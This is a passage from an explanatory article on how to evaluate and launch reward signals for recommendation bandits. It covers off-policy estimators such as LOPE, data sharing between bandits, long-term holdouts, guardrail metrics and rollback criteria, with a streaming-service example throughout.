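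The direct method can also produce narrow intervals around a biased estimate. Lee and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 logged impressions from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, where the policy's true click rate was 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval ran from 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate. Intervals from IPS and related methods included it but were about 20 times as wide, or roughly twice the click rate. The right conclusion was that the log was too small to estimate the rate precisely. Thumbtack reached a similar conclusion about its own log, where no candidate reward detectably beat the existing policy with correct intervals.

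### Budgeting for delays

The protocol ends by adding up the waiting times:

time to a result ≈ delay of the reward + time to enrol enough users + delay of the long-term outcome

For the streaming service, the second-episode signal takes a week, enrolment might take two weeks, and the outcome takes 60 days, for a total of 81 days. Doubling the traffic would save only a week, because it shortens only enrolment. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, a bandit whose reward arrived after 14 days had not settled on a good policy after 60 days.

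Newer estimators are designed to forecast the long-term result sooner. IPS and doubly robust methods can use long-term outcomes from old logs, but they ignore clicks and other early results. A surrogate index uses the early results but assumes that they capture the policy's whole effect on the long-term outcome. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a method called LOPE. LOPE weights the logged data by how common each early result would be under the new policy, rather than by how likely that policy would be to make the logged choice.

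| Early result | Share of visits in the log | Share if the service always shows B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No click | 91.7% | 92.0% | 1.00 |
| Click, no second episode | 6.0% | 4.8% | 0.80 |
| Second episode played | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.39 |

The service can calculate these weights without running the new policy. About 46% of the second-episode plays in the log come from Show B, and multiplying that share by 3 gives a weight of 1.39. Applying the weights to the logged active days gives 1 × 4.8% + 11 × 3.2% = 0.40 per impression, which is correct. The estimate is less noisy than the IPS estimate because every visit contributes, with a weight between 0.8 and 1.4, whereas IPS gives each visit a weight of either 0 or 3.

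If the service recorded only clicks, the same calculation would give 0.30, because a click doesn't indicate which shows people keep watching. LOPE therefore also models the differences between actions that the early results don't explain. Its estimate is right on average if the early results are a valid surrogate or if the model gets those differences right.

Saito and colleagues tested LOPE on three recommendation policies at a music streaming service, with about four million users. They used results from the first week to predict streaming at the end of the third week. The doubly robust method's mean squared error was 9–15% higher than LOPE's, and the surrogate approach's was 11–19% higher. LOPE's improvement is modest, and the horizon was fairly short. LOPE also assumes that the relationship between early and late results stays the same, which may not be true if tastes change with the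 seasons.

Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, learn a policy from logs in which only some visits have the true outcome, such as a rating. They use clicks and viewing time to reduce noise, then correct the predictions wherever the true outcome is available. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) extends long-term forecasts to policies that make a series of decisions. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), simple and stable estimates are available for policies close to the current one. A service that changes its reward gradually may therefore get better forecasts than one that replaces it all at once.

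### Thumbtack's follow-up test

After its analysis, the Thumbtack team launched a new bandit with the reward it had chosen using the protocol. The bandit used LinUCB to choose among five push messages, but made at least 10% of its choices at random so that the team could check its predictions on new data. As predicted, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Adding a signal based on users' sessions did not change the chosen messages, but it roughly tripled the share of users with a non-zero reward.

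The main business metric, however, did not improve. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages. In the segment that produced most of the conversions, the gap between the best and worst of the five messages was about what chance would produce if all five were identical, and no reward can help a bandit choose among equally effective arms. In the one segment where the messages differed, the bandit matched messages to users 43% better than random assignment, but the team calls this finding exploratory.

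The explanation is plausible, but the test provides no evidence that the new reward increases conversions. To get that evidence, the team would have to randomly assign users to bandits trained on the old and new rewards, which it names as the next experiment. A team can also check for this problem before launch by looking at the gap between its best and worst arms. With five identical arms, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. If the observed gap is no larger, writing better messages will probably help more than designing a better reward.

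### Comparing two bandits that share data

A live comparison of two rewards can give misleading results if both bandits learn from the same log. Brennan, Lin and colleagues found evidence of this problem on a large recommender system (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). Their experiment assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Among countries using the old algorithm, those whose viewing overlapped more with that of countries using the new one also engaged more with recent content. This suggests that data from the new algorithm had influenced the old one's recommendations.

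Sharing data between bandits can even reverse the result. Suppose one bandit explores on 10% of visits and another never explores. The second learns from the first one's exploration without using any of its own visits to explore, so it looks better in the test. Once the service gives it all the traffic, exploration stops, and it may get stuck on Show A. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that the comparison can favor the worse algorithm when that algorithm explores too little, but still picks the better one when the worse one explores too much.

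As a simple check, they suggest gradually giving more traffic to the bandit that seems better. If the average result across all users gets worse, the comparison is probably wrong. Training each bandit only on its own users' data addresses the problem more directly, but Brennan and colleagues point out that this leaves each bandit with less data, which hurts the smaller group more. Comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the comparison avoids that imbalance.

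### Long-running experiments and holdouts

According to Sigerson and colleagues, most experiments on online platforms last between three days and three months. That is often too short to see the full effect on retention. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%. At Spotify, too, the increase in listening took weeks to appear.

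The sign of an effect can also change over time. When Facebook began filtering out less relevant notifications, people spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. A streaming service that tested a notification reward for two weeks might reach the wrong conclusion.

To measure such effects after launch, the service can keep a small random share of subscribers on the old reward for months as a holdout group and compare them with everyone else. If the new reward adds 0.3 active days per subscriber over 60 days and the standard deviation is again 15, an even split needs about 40,000 subscribers in each group to detect this difference. If millions of others have the new reward, a holdout of about 20,000 is enough.

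Platforms also keep broader holdouts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a group of Facebook users who are shielded from all the changes being tested, so the company can measure their combined effect. Such a group can show that a service is getting worse, but not which reward is responsible.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, lists unstable cookies, which make it hard to recognise the same person months later, and survivorship bias. A subscription service can recognise its users by their accounts, and it can avoid survivorship bias by counting people who cancel as having zero active days. Another problem is that a bandit keeps learning, so, as Sigerson and colleagues note, a long test measures the effect of a changing series of policies rather than one fixed policy.

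### Measuring what users learn

A long test combines the effect of today's recommendations with the effect of what people have learned from earlier ones. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they separated the two at Google to find out whether seeing many poor ads makes people less likely to click on later ones, an effect they call ads blindness.

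One group saw a changed set of advertisements, often for about three months, while a control group saw the usual ones. Both groups then saw the same advertisements during a "post-period", so any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what people had experienced before. For example, if 8.0% of the control group and 7.6% of the other group clicked in the post-period, the changed advertisements had reduced people's willingness to click by 5%.

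A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To track the change during the treatment, the team drew a new comparison group each day from people who normally saw the usual advertisements. That day, this group and the long-term group saw the same changed advertisements, but only the long-term group had been seeing them for weeks. The difference between the groups grew over time and levelled off along a roughly exponential curve.

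People's response depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked. Google used this finding to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. In 2011 it changed its advertising auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited users and the business.

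The streaming service could use a post-period to find out whether a click reward makes subscribers trust its recommendations less. It would have to show both groups the same shows. Using the same policy for both wouldn't guarantee that, because a contextual bandit bases its choices on recent viewing, which will differ between the groups after three months. A shelf of randomly chosen shows would avoid the problem.

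*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft method that estimates users' learning from an ordinary experiment, without the extra groups. The method is easier to run, but a seasonal change in the treatment's effect can look like learning.

### Separate readings for each stakeholder

One overall score can hide a loss to one party behind a gain to another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify evaluates each metric separately and recommends a launch only if the results meet four conditions. The streaming service could adapt these conditions as follows.

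| Kind of metric | Example | Condition for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Active days per subscriber | At least one metric improves significantly |
| Guardrail | Active days among new subscribers | For every metric, the data rule out a loss larger than an agreed margin |
| Deterioration | Cancellations, and all the metrics above | No metric gets significantly worse |
| Quality | Number of users in each group | No sign that the experiment is faulty |

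A change passes the guardrail only if the test shows that any loss is below the margin. This is stricter than finding no significant harm, because a small test seldom finds significant harm even when the harm is real.

Requiring a change to clear every guardrail makes good changes fail more often. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of clearing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of clearing them all. To keep the overall chance at 80%, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted 20% failure rate among the ten guardrails and the success metric. Each test then needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as 80% power would. A team should therefore reserve guardrails for the interests it intends to protect.

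Measuring the effect on creators requires a different kind of test. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment that randomises users can't capture the effect on advertisers or publishers, or how they respond. Similarly, Show C appears to subscribers in both groups, so the test can measure its share of impressions in each but not whether its creator will make another series. One design that Brennan and colleagues study divides both users and items into two groups, and users see only the items in their own group. This would let the service compare creators, but each subscriber would have a smaller catalogue.

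### Rollback and repeat checks

The team should decide before launch what would make it return to the old reward. These criteria have to include quick signals, because the 60-day outcome arrives too late to prevent early harm. The streaming service might roll back if hides rise by 20%, if new creators' share of impressions falls below 10%, or if the first 60-day results are less than 90% of the forecast. Lee and colleagues also recommend monitoring the long-term outcome and keeping the existing policy ready as a fallback. For a bandit, this means saving a copy of the old policy, because a policy that has kept learning from the new reward's data may no longer behave as it did.

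Checking a live test repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the team checks the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% significance level, a change with no effect has about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. Sequential tests avoid this increase by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

A reward that passes every test can still go out of date. Sigerson and colleagues note that a surrogate learned from old notification experiments can stop working as the notifications change. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the arm-level check periodically, which requires continuing to choose some recommendations at random. If the streaming service chose at random on 10% of visits, it would lose about 2% of its active days compared with always showing B. Choosing at random on 1% of visits would reduce the loss to about 0.2%, but collecting the same amount of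 data would take ten times as long.

### Decisions and the evidence they need

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Accept a proxy as a candidate | In a randomised log, arms with a higher proxy have better long-term outcomes, including the arm the proxy ranks first |
| Use a contextual bandit | It beats the best fixed arm and a bandit without context, as well as random choice |
| Choose between two suitable proxies | Replay shows which one a bandit learns from faster |
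| Believe an offline gain | A correctly calculated interval excludes zero, and enough logged visits match the policy |
| Start a live test | The arms differ by more than chance would explain, and the schedule allows for every delay |
| Believe a live comparison | Each bandit trained on its own data, or overall results held up as the apparent winner got more traffic |
| Launch | The long-term outcome improved, and the data rule out an unacceptable loss for each protected group |
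| Keep the reward | Subscribers still do better than the holdout group, and outcomes match forecasts |
| Roll back | A metric crosses a limit that the team set before launch, in a test that allows for repeated looks |
| Revise the proxy | New random data show weaker agreement between the proxy and the outcome across arms |
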